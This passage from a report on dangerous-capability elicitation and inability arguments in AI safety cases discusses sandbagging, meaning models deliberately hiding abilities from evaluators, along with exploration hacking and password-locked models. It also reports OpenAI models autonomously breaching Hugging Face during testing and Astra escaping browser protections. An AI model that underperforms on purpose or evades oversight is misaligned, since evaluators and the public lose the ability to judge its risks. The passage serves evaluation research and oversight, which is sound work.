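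Clymer expects the third step to hold in many cases of supervised fine-tuning, because a model that sandbags has to do extra reasoning about being tested, and training can improve the score by removing that reasoning. This is a small change, like removing refusals, which takes few examples. The single-demonstration results for Cedar and Oak support his view. But if the model sandbags on only a few of many training tasks, the penalty may be too small to change its behaviour. Training may also fail to elicit an ability that the model acquires only while working, for example over a month on one project.

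Reinforcement learning can also fail to reveal an ability if the model avoids trying the strategies that training would reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to underperform in this way could resist reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on example solutions quickly recovered the ability. Clymer suggests that people propose a strategy, check that the model tries it properly, and provide demonstrations if it performs suspiciously badly.

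### Whether artificial hiding resembles the real thing

Researchers made the models in all these tests underperform. If natural sandbagging works differently, a method that succeeds in these tests may fail on it.

There is some evidence that artificially hidden abilities are easier to recover than naturally hidden ones. Most researchers hide an ability by fine-tuning a finished model, and further fine-tuning may easily undo that. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on a toy task. Models that learned to hide the ability from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. That is still a small amount of data, but the models were far smaller and simpler than current ones. Researchers also often train the model to do the hidden task well, which may make the ability easier to elicit than a natural one. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found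 a way to stop AI models* adds that the tasks in the weak-supervision study were short and had only one step, whereas a long project offers many more opportunities for subtle sabotage.

However, artificial sandbagging may be harder to detect than sandbagging a model chooses by itself. Cedar and Oak had learned directly when to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it in text that evaluators could read. A model that decides to sandbag by itself may have to work out when and how, which could reveal what it is doing. In AISI's trial game, one sandbagger that had learned from instructions to underperform sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. The blue team's poor results may therefore understate how well evaluators can detect sandbagging, and the fine-tuning results may overstate how well they can recover hidden abilities.

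Clymer replies that his argument shouldn't depend much on why a model underperforms. If fine-tuning recovers abilities that researchers have hidden in several different ways, it will probably work on a natural case too. This is reasonable, but the evidence so far is mixed, and at least some methods do depend on how the model hides the ability. Le and colleagues found that the settings that worked on models told to underperform recovered nothing from models trained to underperform. They also built their own version of the resistant model, and neither their method nor fine-tuning recovered more than 19% of its hidden performance.

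These tests can only show whether a method recovers performance that researchers have already seen. Making the tests more varied does not remove this limit, because researchers cannot build a test around an ability that nobody has yet elicited. Dangerous-capability evaluations are most likely to miss abilities of this kind.

### What a good recovery rate supports

The evaluators in the programming-exam example could make three locked copies of the laptop model, each hiding its ability in a different way, and give them to colleagues who don't know the passwords or the true scores. The colleagues would follow the registered protocol with the same budget as in the real test. Suppose they recover 95%, 90% and 35% of the hidden ability. The most useful result is that the protocol misses most of an ability hidden in the third way, which the 73% average would not show. The evaluators should improve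 the protocol and try it on new locked copies before using it on the real model.

A low recovery rate is strong evidence against a method, because the ability was certainly there. A high rate supports only the conclusion that the method can recover abilities of about that size, hidden in those ways, on similar tasks. Testing only a few models limits the conclusion further. AISI's single-demonstration training succeeded on both sandbaggers in the final game, but if they were a random sample of all sandbagging models, the 95% lower confidence bound on the method's success rate would be only 22%. Eleven successes out of eleven would raise the bound to 76%, but only if the models differed in how they hid their abilities. The eleven that Le and colleagues built all used the same kind of password lock.

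Evaluators also shouldn't use recovery to correct the score of an ordinary model. Suppose elicitation raises the laptop model's score from 14% to 20%, and the same protocol recovered 60% on the locked copies. Dividing the six-point gain by 0.6 gives ten points, for an estimated true score of 24%. That would be right only if the protocol also recovered 60% of what the ordinary model was failing to show. An ability that the protocol doesn't affect at all adds nothing to the six points, so the corrected score leaves it out too.

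The elicitation gap can still be large even when a team recovers 100% of the ability hidden behind a password. The password reveals what a model can already do when prompted, but an attacker may add better tools, a scaffold or much more training.

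## Stating and defending the bound in a safety case

After a model has failed a test, its developer may want to write that the model "lacks the capability". No test can support that statement, because it covers every method that anyone might ever use. A safety case needs a narrower claim, which a reviewer can check part by part:

> We claim, with the stated confidence, that actors with this skill, budget and access cannot use this model to reach a score of X on these tasks before this date.

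In the notation used to define the elicitation gap, with E containing every method open to those actors before that date, the claim is

max over e in E of S(m, e, T) < X.

The exam evaluators might claim that, until the exam in May, a good programmer with 100 hours, £300 and a copy of the model could not get it to solve 40% of such problems within 36,000 tokens each. The university can then see that the evaluators would need new evidence if ten students pooled £3,000 or the exam moved to September, whereas "the model can't pass the exam" would appear to cover both cases.

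The claim also has to name the version of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A low score from Fable on those tasks would be little evidence about what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

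### From the top claim to the test results

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to structure an inability argument for hacking. It breaks each broad claim into narrower ones until evaluators can test them. It also lists "defeaters", reasons a claim might fail despite its evidence.

| Step | Claim | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Separate arguments for conventional and novel attacks |
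| Risk models | The system gives no dangerous help with the easiest conventional attacks | Threat research and outside experts |
| Proxy tasks | A system that fails these hacking exercises cannot give that help | Expert judgement and tests on people of known skill |
| Evaluation settings | The tests cover the ways an attacker would use the system | Expert review of the set-ups |
| Results | The system scores below the threshold in each setting | Scores and independent checks |
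| Elicitation | The evaluators drew out as much ability as the risk model requires | Records of the search, outside review and fine-tuning |

A risk model specifies an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In the main example, someone with technical skills but no hacking expertise uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The help counts as dangerous if it raises this person to a cybersecurity apprentice's level. Evaluators therefore need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises without the AI system. They also need to test the system both as an assistant to a person and as an agent working alone, because an attacker with some skill could build an agent.

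Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest attacks because a system that cannot help with those probably cannot help with harder ones. This is reasonable if abilities develop in order of difficulty, but models sometimes solve hard tasks and fail easier ones. A system that is no use to a beginner might still save an expert weeks of work, so a reviewer should ask for at least one test with a skilled attacker.

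Novel attacks are harder to fit into the argument, because evaluators cannot test for an attack nobody has thought of. The template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the template places this evidence directly under the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, without an argument connecting them. They are right, because monitoring may show that a developer would notice a new kind of attack, but the attack would still harm its first victims.

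### The elicitation claim

A developer needs the elicitation claim to move from "the system scored badly" to "the system cannot do this". Goemans and colleagues divide it into two claims: that there was no "prosaic underelicitation", meaning evaluators not trying hard enough, and that there was no sandbagging. They assume, without support, that these are the only important ways to underestimate a model.

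How hard evaluators need to try depends on the attacker in the risk model. For a sophisticated attacker, Goemans and colleagues want repeated rounds of work on prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, until no spurious failures remain and further effort brings little gain. They suggest several kinds of evidence:

- a report on the elicitation work and transcripts of individual runs, which an independent reviewer has checked
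- adherence to outside guidelines, such as METR's, and audits of the developer's quality management
- regular checks of public leaderboards for techniques the evaluators have missed
- the results of fine-tuning

The first two show that evaluators worked carefully, while the last two are better evidence about how much ability remains unelicited. All have defeaters. For example, people with a better scaffold may keep it secret, and a nation state may have a private collection of software vulnerabilities that would be better training data than the evaluators had.

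For both problems, Goemans and colleagues recommend a conservative threshold, so that a moderate improvement after release would not make the system dangerous. Setting the threshold lower has the same effect as adding an elicitation margin to the score. Either way, the developer has to decide how large to make the allowance.

### Twelve successes in a hundred

Suppose a developer tests a model once on each of 100 hacking exercises, and the model solves 12. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model solves 50% of them. The Wilson method, a standard way to put an interval around a proportion, gives an upper 95% limit of 19.8%, which allows only for sampling error.

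The developer now adds an elicitation margin in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a fixed factor. A 19.8% chance of success gives odds of 0.198 / 0.802 ≈ 0.247.

METR's comparisons with GPT-4 supply two possible margins. Better scaffolds raised the model's score from 30% to 38%, which multiplied the odds by 1.43. OpenAI's post-training had raised it from 5% to 30%, which multiplied them by 8.14. The adjusted limits are

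small margin: 0.247 × 1.43 ≈ 0.353, or 26%

large margin: 0.247 × 8.14 ≈ 2.01, or 67%.

With the same test results, the developer can claim that the model stays below the threshold using the small margin but not the large one. The argument fails for any margin that multiplies the odds by more than about four.

More testing would not resolve this, because the large margin would raise the success rate to 53% even if the developer knew that the true rate under its own method was exactly 12%. With that margin, the bound would stay below 50% only if the model solved at most four of the 100 exercises, compared with 31 for the small margin.

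The result also depends on the scale. The rise from 5% to 30% is 25 percentage points, and adding 25 points to 19.8% gives about 45%, which passes. Using log-odds keeps the result from exceeding 100%, but this does not prove that better elicitation multiplies the odds by the same factor for every model. Evaluators should register the scale with the margin, and report the results on both scales if the choice changes the decision.

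### Choosing a margin that can survive review

Other measured gains give a wide range of margins when applied to the same 19.8%:

| Measured gain | Change in score | Adjusted upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Better scaffolds, GPT-4 | 30% to 38% | 26% |
| Standard scaffold to Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% to 55.4% | 27% |
| Weak to strong elicitation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% to 62.2% | 45% |
| Post-training, GPT-4 | 5% to 30% | 67% |
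| Naptime on buffer overflows, GPT-4 Turbo | 5% to 71% | 92% |

A developer could use this table to justify almost any decision. It should therefore choose the comparison before seeing the score, and explain why the gap in that comparison resembles the gap between its own evaluators and the attacker.

The small GPT-4 margin is appropriate when the attacker can only build scaffolds around a finished model that the evaluators have already elicited well. Even if the true gain was 16 points, which is consistent with METR's data, the adjusted limit would be 33%, well below the threshold. The large margin is appropriate when the attacker can train the model for the dangerous task and the model has had little such training, as is probably true of many commercial models.

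The comparison should also cover a period as long as the bound is meant to last. A retest that measures how much six months of new methods improved an older model's performance supports a margin for about six months. A developer that wants a two-year bound needs evidence covering two years, or a forecast with much wider uncertainty.

Researchers probably published some of the larger gains in the table because they were striking, so a margin based on the largest gain would be too high for most models. A developer may argue for a smaller margin, but should support it with results on its own model. The best evidence would be a fine-tuning run or a second team's attempt on similar tasks, with the final score measured on new tasks.

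### METR's example protocol

In METR's 2024 protocol for autonomous abilities, evaluators add a margin to the final score before comparing it with the threshold. The margin accounts for later elicitation, or for further training if the developer plans it.

The protocol measures ability as a time horizon. METR groups tasks into levels, each covering tasks four times as long as the level before, and adds up the model's success rates across the levels. If the total is L, the horizon in hours is

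H = 4^L / 60.

Small improvements at several levels can therefore lengthen the horizon considerably. Suppose a model has a horizon of 30 minutes, and better elicitation would raise its success rate by 20 percentage points at each of three levels. L would rise by 0.6, and the horizon would become 30 × 4^0.6 ≈ 69 minutes.

That would take the model past the only safety limit METR was willing to suggest. METR thought a model with a measured time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even if the developer then increased effective training compute up to fourfold. It called this bound very conservative and said it had no defensible general mapping from scores to safeguards. The limit is little help with the strongest current models. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours on METR's later measure of time horizon, which is calculated differently.

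If a developer's team spends a month on elicitation without large gains, METR considers this "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and progress elsewhere may make the same improvement easy a year later. A month of failed work can therefore justify reducing the margin for the near future, but not omitting it.

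### What a reviewer should challenge

A reviewer can test a bounded claim by trying to break each part of it.

| Challenge | Evidence that would answer it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger team would score higher | A second team with the attacker's skills and budget fails to beat the result | Both teams may have missed the same method |
| A new scaffold would raise the score | Tests with the best public scaffolds, and a margin from retests of older models | Private scaffolds and later inventions |
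| Fine-tuning would unlock more | Several training runs on the dangerous task itself | The attacker may have better data |
| Someone could steal the weights | Tests with full access and without refusals, or strong evidence of security | How well security would withstand a skilled thief |
| The model may be sandbagging | Fine-tuning on the dangerous task, and recovery tests on models with known hidden abilities | It may hide abilities in some other way |
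| The tasks do not represent the danger | Results from people of known skill, and expert review of other routes to harm | Routes that nobody has considered |

A new scaffold can quickly overturn a result. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post about Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that Anthropic itself found a 427-fold speed-up using an experimental scaffold on a task whose threshold was 100-fold. A reviewer should ask whether anyone had tried such a scaffold on the other tasks, because a safety case shouldn't rely on low scores from a weaker scaffold.

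A developer that sells access through an API may have tested only what customers can do with the model. If a criminal group could steal the weights, the evaluators must either fine-tune the model as that group would or show that theft is very unlikely. The second option makes the safety case depend on the developer's security as well as the model's inability to cause harm.

Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a scheming model could not keep sandbagging through fine-tuning without a sudden jump in ability. In AISI's auditing game, however, training one model on other tasks did not reveal its hidden hacking ability, which makes the claim look too confident. Reviewers should therefore check which tasks the evaluators used for fine-tuning.

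Some developers argue instead that a model cannot scheme because it does not know enough about its own situation or cannot act stealthily. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) criticises versions of this argument that do not show that every route to harm requires those two abilities. Safety engineers usually list the routes first and then argue about each one. The same check works for misuse, where a low test score offers no reassurance if an attacker could cause the harm without any of the tested skills.

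### When the bound expires

A bound should expire on the last date its evidence covers. The exam claim ends in May because the evaluators considered only methods a student could use before then. The developer of a commercial model might set a date six months ahead and agree to retest the model or strengthen its safeguards by then.

Some events should end the claim early:

- The developer changes the model, offers fine-tuning or adds a tool that the evaluators did not test.
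- Someone publishes a method that beats the evaluators' own by more than the margin on similar tasks.
- Computing prices fall enough for the attacker's budget to buy more tokens than the evaluators tested.
- The weights leak.
- An incident shows that someone has obtained more from the model than the claim allows.

The price trigger is easy to overlook. If the price of tokens halves, a claim about an attacker with £10,000 has to cover twice as many tokens, even if nobody invents a better elicitation method.

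Retesting after a crossing may still detect it late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place danger on a single scale and assume that tests can miss dangers but never raise false alarms. If tests are equally sensitive everywhere, with sensitivity r, the chance that they have detected a crossing when the model is a distance d past the threshold is

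1 − e^(−rd).

This chance is zero at the moment of crossing. If r is, for illustration, 2 per model generation, the chance takes one and a half generations to reach 95%. The equation is a simple theoretical model, but it supports setting the trigger for retesting well below the threshold that matters.

Retests also cost money. METR planned for its 2024 protocol to take about a month and cost less than $2 million, so a developer running it ten times a year would spend up to $20 million. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that fast development and rising computing costs are putting evaluators under pressure just as abilities are becoming harder to measure. A promise to retest is more credible if the safety case names the team and its budget.

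METR suggested in 2024 that a developer whose model reaches a worrying score should often pause and build a better evaluation before paying for expensive safeguards. It also warned that the developer would be under intense pressure to build one that gives the answer it wants. The developer should therefore treat the model as above the threshold until the new evaluation is finished, and outside experts should review the plan for the new evaluation before anyone runs it.

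These arrangements work only if the developer can act on a bad result. With a closed model, the developer can withdraw access, add safeguards or remove a tool. It cannot recall published weights, and Goemans and colleagues add that monitoring may not catch harm in time when other people use an open model.

An expiry date on an open-weight model shows when the evidence is no longer valid, but it doesn't give readers a way to respond. The developer has to make a case before release that covers the model's whole useful life, which requires a larger margin, fine-tuning by a strong team and a lower threshold. If the developer can't defend a margin for that long, it shouldn't use an inability argument to justify publishing the weights.

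### How much confidence the argument can support

The "95%" in the worked case describes sampling error, but a safety case has other ways to fail. Suppose reviewers judge the sampling limit 97.5% likely to hold, the margin 90% likely to be large enough, the tasks 85% likely to represent the danger, the choice of attacker 90% likely to be right and sandbagging 95% likely to be absent. These figures are invented. If the five judgements are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

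0.975 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 64%.

The model may still be safe in the other 36% of cases, for reasons outside the argument. But a developer that wrote "95% confident" on the front page would be reporting its confidence in only one of the five judgements.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) does this calculation for a small part of the cyber template, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. The claim depends on seven components. Multiplying the paper's example probabilities for these components gives a confidence of 0.2, while a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gives zero. To reach 95% confidence in this claim alone, each component would need a probability of about 99.3%.

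Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high figures for judgements about future events. Their arithmetic also makes careful cases look worse, since each additional uncertain claim lowers the total. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim could raise it, and the components may not be independent. They still think the exercise is worthwhile because it shows developers which doubts matter most. That seems the best use of the numbers for an elicitation claim. In the invented example, the tasks are the weakest point, so the developer should improve them before running more samples.

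The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which summarises the Goemans template, gives a simpler rule. The institute considers the argument good for systems with low enough abilities, but says confidence should fall as results approach the threshold. The worked case shows why. Even the large margin would give an upper limit of only 38% if the model had solved two exercises instead of 12, and even the small margin would give 59% if it had solved 40. Between these scores, the decision depends on a margin that nobody can measure precisely.

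Barnett and Thiergart propose stricter rules in *Declare and Justify*. Regulators would require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, unless publication would help attackers, and outside experts would review the justifications. If the justifications were inadequate, development would have to stop, even if no test had shown a danger. They think developers may be able to justify the claim that elicitation was adequate for assessing misuse risks if evaluators have deeper access than the public, but they see no current way to justify it for risks from a system acting on its own.

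This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has better access to the model than anyone else. Its weakness is that someone still has to decide what margin is adequate, and the sources that recommend margins do not agree on one. A regulator could make the rule easier to apply by specifying which comparisons can support a margin and who may review them.

METR has a different objection, which better elicitation cannot remove. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, 2025) calls testing before release probably necessary but "insufficient to ensure safety on its own". Someone may steal a model before release, employees may misuse it, or it may act against its developer's wishes during training or internal use. METR wants developers to test models at least before widespread internal use, forecast abilities before training, and improve security and monitoring.

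The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face supports this view. According to Axios, OpenAI's models carried it out autonomously during safety testing. A bound that starts on the release date would not have covered it. METR still tests models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* places more weight on how models behave inside the company, whether they could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much they speed up AI research.

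Feakins and colleagues extend the criticism to the whole development process. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and that crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. For AI, those choices might include removing dangerous material from training data. This would strengthen an inability argument because the developer could explain why the model lacks an ability, as well as report that it failed a test. The developer would still need to test this explanation, since the model may learn the same skill from other material.

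### Where inability arguments still apply in 2026

An inability argument about hacking can no longer support the release of Astra, OpenAI's strongest model. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

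OpenAI had not yet shown that Astra could do this, but it tightened security and paused internal work that did not meet the new standard. A developer should respond to a failed bound in the same way, without waiting for proof of danger, because the safety case depended on evidence that the danger was absent.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser, escaped its protections and run commands on the host computer. These successes are stronger evidence of what the model can do than any low score could be, because better elicitation cannot overturn them. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, arguing that its safeguards made severe harm sufficiently unlikely.

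Elicitation still matters in that argument. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A better attacker might find requests that succeed more often, so the developer again needs a claim about particular actors, budgets and dates, this time about how much help those actors could get despite the safeguards.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold for biology and chemistry concerns whether a model can help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 concerns whether it can replace expert researchers or speed up their work substantially. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as past CB-1 but not CB-2, so it still makes an inability claim only for CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a related model, says that Anthropic already treats several of its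 models as past CB-1.

The CB-2 claim is harder to defend than the CB-1 claim was, because the evaluators have to stand in for expert researchers. MCNAIR found that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May 2026, more than three months before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. It recommends new third-party tests, more tests with human participants and independent risk assessments. Until these are available, reviewers should check whether the existing tests still leave enough margin below the threshold.

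Anthropic made another inability claim in July 2026, when it reported that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research and was not close to replacing the company's research staff. The claim may be correct, but "not close" is hard to check. A bounded version would specify the research tasks, the computing budget, the amount of human help and the date by which Anthropic would test again.

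Inability arguments also remain useful for smaller models and for individual parts of a safeguards case. The AI Security Institute notes that a developer relying on safeguards against misuse must still show that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. OpenAI's tests of whether Astra would attack the surrounding security systems do not show this. Astra made no attempts, but a model may still be capable of an attack that it does not try in a test.

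## Checking a published claim against rules and practice

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model and what safeguards it added. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they weigh test results against safeguards. In either document, a developer may claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. A reader can check that claim against the rules that apply to the developer and against what other developers have disclosed.

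### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's rules on elicitation are in the safety and security chapter of its code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding law. They may also show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the Act's rules on these models on 2 August 2026, with powers to demand information, get access to a model or order its recall.

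Appendix 3 of the Code requires signatories to make their evaluations internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Internal validity means a result is as accurate as possible within the test setting. A developer might show this with large enough samples, reruns with stronger and weaker prompts, and close reading of transcripts. External validity means the result is a fair proxy for behaviour outside the test, which a developer might show by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. For reproducibility, the developer might give its data, code and elicitation techniques to the AI Office, the regulator that receives its reports. These are examples, so a developer can choose other evidence.

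Signatories must carry out elicitation to "at least a state-of-the-art level", using techniques that minimise both under-elicitation and the risk of sandbagging. At a minimum, these techniques must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" and the scaffolds and tools that people are likely to use with the model, including those in products the developer is only considering. A company that plans to sell a coding agent would therefore find it hard to justify testing the model with only a plain command line.

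The duty to match misuse actors resembles the bounded claim in a safety case because it ties the elicitation effort to particular people, but the developer chooses those people when it writes its risk scenarios. The Code defines attackers more concretely for security, where one type is comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. Developers don't have to use that definition for elicitation, but if a system card described its attacker in as much detail, a reader could judge whether the evaluators had matched that attacker.

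Evaluators must have enough computing power for long runs and reruns, enough engineering support to find the bugs and refusals that lower scores, and suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is exempt or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. If the developer found nobody qualified, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

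The Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. It doesn't specify how large the margin should be or how to calculate it. The reference to past accuracy gives developers a reason to retest older models and find out how far their original scores fell short.

Appendix 3 doesn't require developers to register their elicitation plans before testing. They must define their capability tiers in a framework and justify how they will use them, which makes it harder to move a threshold later, but they can still choose the elicitation method after seeing results. The duty to meet or exceed best practice probably doesn't oblige signatories to pre-register either. The international network of government institutes describes pre-registration as best practice, but the Code defines best practice as what the developers of such models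 accept.

The Code exempts "similarly safe or safer" models from outside evaluation, and their developers don't have to publish summaries of their reports. A model can qualify if it scores no higher than an older reference model on a set of quick benchmarks and the developer foresees no materially different risks. The developer must follow the elicitation rules on those benchmarks and allow for measurement error, but weak elicitation could still make the new model look no better than the old one. Any mistake about the old model also carries over to the new one, as it could have from o3 to gpt-oss. A model that was already on the market when the Code appeared can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment. If a system card relies on this exemption, the reader needs to know how the developer tested the reference model.

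### What the regulator sees

Before releasing a model, Code signatories send the AI Office a Model Report. It must explain how they elicited the model, how they scored each test and what safety margin they used. They must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. These are similar to the expiry conditions in a bounded claim.

The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a fault affects half of the runs, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five samples contains it. If it affects one run in ten, the chance is 41%. The AI Office would need 29 samples to raise that to 95%, and it can ask the developer for that many.

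The public gets much less, because signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they may remove sensitive material. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the Code doesn't explicitly require it to describe the elicitation. A public summary with little detail therefore doesn't show that the developer broke the Code, and an outsider can't tell whether the full report is more detailed.

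### Guidance in the United States

American guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the initial public draft of AI 800-2, which the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released on 30 January 2026 and kept open for comment until 31 March. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to that draft in its guide.

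The draft covers automatically scored tests of language models and agents. NIST acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. The network's guide draws three principles from the draft: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and evaluators should control costs. These principles can conflict in a dangerous-capability test. Identical prompts help readers compare models but may suit one model poorly, and running fewer attempts saves money but makes it easier to miss a rare success. A developer that says it followed AI 800-2 has therefore told the reader little about how hard it tried to elicit the dangerous ability.

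### The companies' own frameworks

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first company framework for severe AI risks in 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. GovAI also says these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as voluntary, and the company uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from it. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic concedes that people may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment, and says the best solution is probably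 for third parties to judge the arguments.

Anthropic (2026) has since made two more revisions. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a company governance body, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's summaries of these versions include no commitment to fix elicitation plans in advance.

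The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company as saying in the framework that it regards any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. By that standard, the company needs a margin or other evidence as well as a low score. OpenAI plans frequent automated tests that use few resources and less frequent, more rigorous "Deep Dives." But the commentary notes that the framework leaves out the details of the capability evaluations, so evaluators can't be held to a particular elicitation plan under it.

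In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which relates its practices to California's law and the EU Code. The original *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis for how OpenAI manages severe risks.

### What Anthropic admitted in 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version of its policy. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The company said it believed "the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low".

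A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, who said they worked on the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, corrected this. The commenter wrote that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

The two statements could lead to the same decision, but they make different claims. Suppose a model scores 12% and the threshold is 50%. A reader of Anthropic's statement might expect better elicitation to raise the score to 14%. On the commenter's account, the score might rise to 30% and still be safely below the threshold. The second claim requires a much larger margin, and it stops being true sooner as models improve.

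Anthropic reported other departures from the policy. It finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation, and it then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so they would not have to rush. It also replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy evaluation with ones it considered a stronger test. Both decisions may well have improved the evaluations. With a deviation log, readers could have checked whether the staff who changed the tasks had already seen results.

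Anthropic's earlier policy had called for a buffer covering a sixfold increase in scale, so that the company would notice a model approaching a threshold. Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer. It could not make confident predictions with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough estimates.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. A reader should give a subjective judgement like this less weight than a measured score well below a threshold, and look for the names and reasoning of the people who made it.

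### Three system cards compared

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures with the elicitation rules in the EU Code. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The table gives its findings for the other three developers. The comparison dates from November 2025, and those three have all released stronger models since.

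| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts and budgets | Five attempts at virology questions; flexible token limits in hacking tests | 12 attempts at hacking exercises; repeated runs of AI research tasks | 10 to 50 attempts at hacking tests; 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours on AI research tasks |
| Scaffolds and tools | Resets and automatic summaries in one hacking test; tools in hacking and weapons tests | Tools in hacking tests; scaffolds "where relevant" | Scaffolds in hacking, AI research and deception tests; tools in hacking tests |
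| Prompts | Revised after studying failures in weapons tests | Improved "where relevant" | Adapted in hacking and weapons tests |
| Helpful-only version or other special training | Helpful-only versions in weapons tests | Used "where relevant" | None listed |

Anthropic discloses most clearly which techniques its staff used in which tests. OpenAI reported special training, scaffolds and better prompts, but its system card did not specify which evaluations used them. A reader who sees a low score on a biology test therefore can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or refused to share it.

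Google DeepMind disclosed the most useful figures on running time. Forty-three runs of 45 minutes add up to about 32 hours, as do 16 runs of two hours. With the scores for each set, a reader can see whether the model gains more from additional attempts or from longer ones, and better guess the effect of a larger budget.

There were too few attempts to rule out success by a determined attacker. If a model fails an exercise in all 12 independent attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. After 50 straight failures, it could still be as high as 5.8%, and at that rate an attacker with 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

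The Future of Life Institute recorded which techniques each developer mentioned, so two hours of work on prompts would look the same as two months in its comparison. The comparison lists no staff hours, stopping rules or estimates of the remaining elicitation gap.

Carro and colleagues also find that developers give very little information in recent system cards about why they chose the tests they report, or whether they ran others and left them out. A reader who sees one low score therefore doesn't know how many higher scores were left out, if any.

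STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is meant to make such omissions easier to spot. It lists what a developer should disclose about a test so that outsiders can judge whether they have enough detail to assess it. Using the same headings for every model would also make system cards easier to compare.

More detailed reporting is possible. OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss states the attacker, budget and limitations, which gives readers much more to challenge than a list of techniques would.

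### Questions for a reader to ask

Each of these questions comes from a weakness in a published evaluation:

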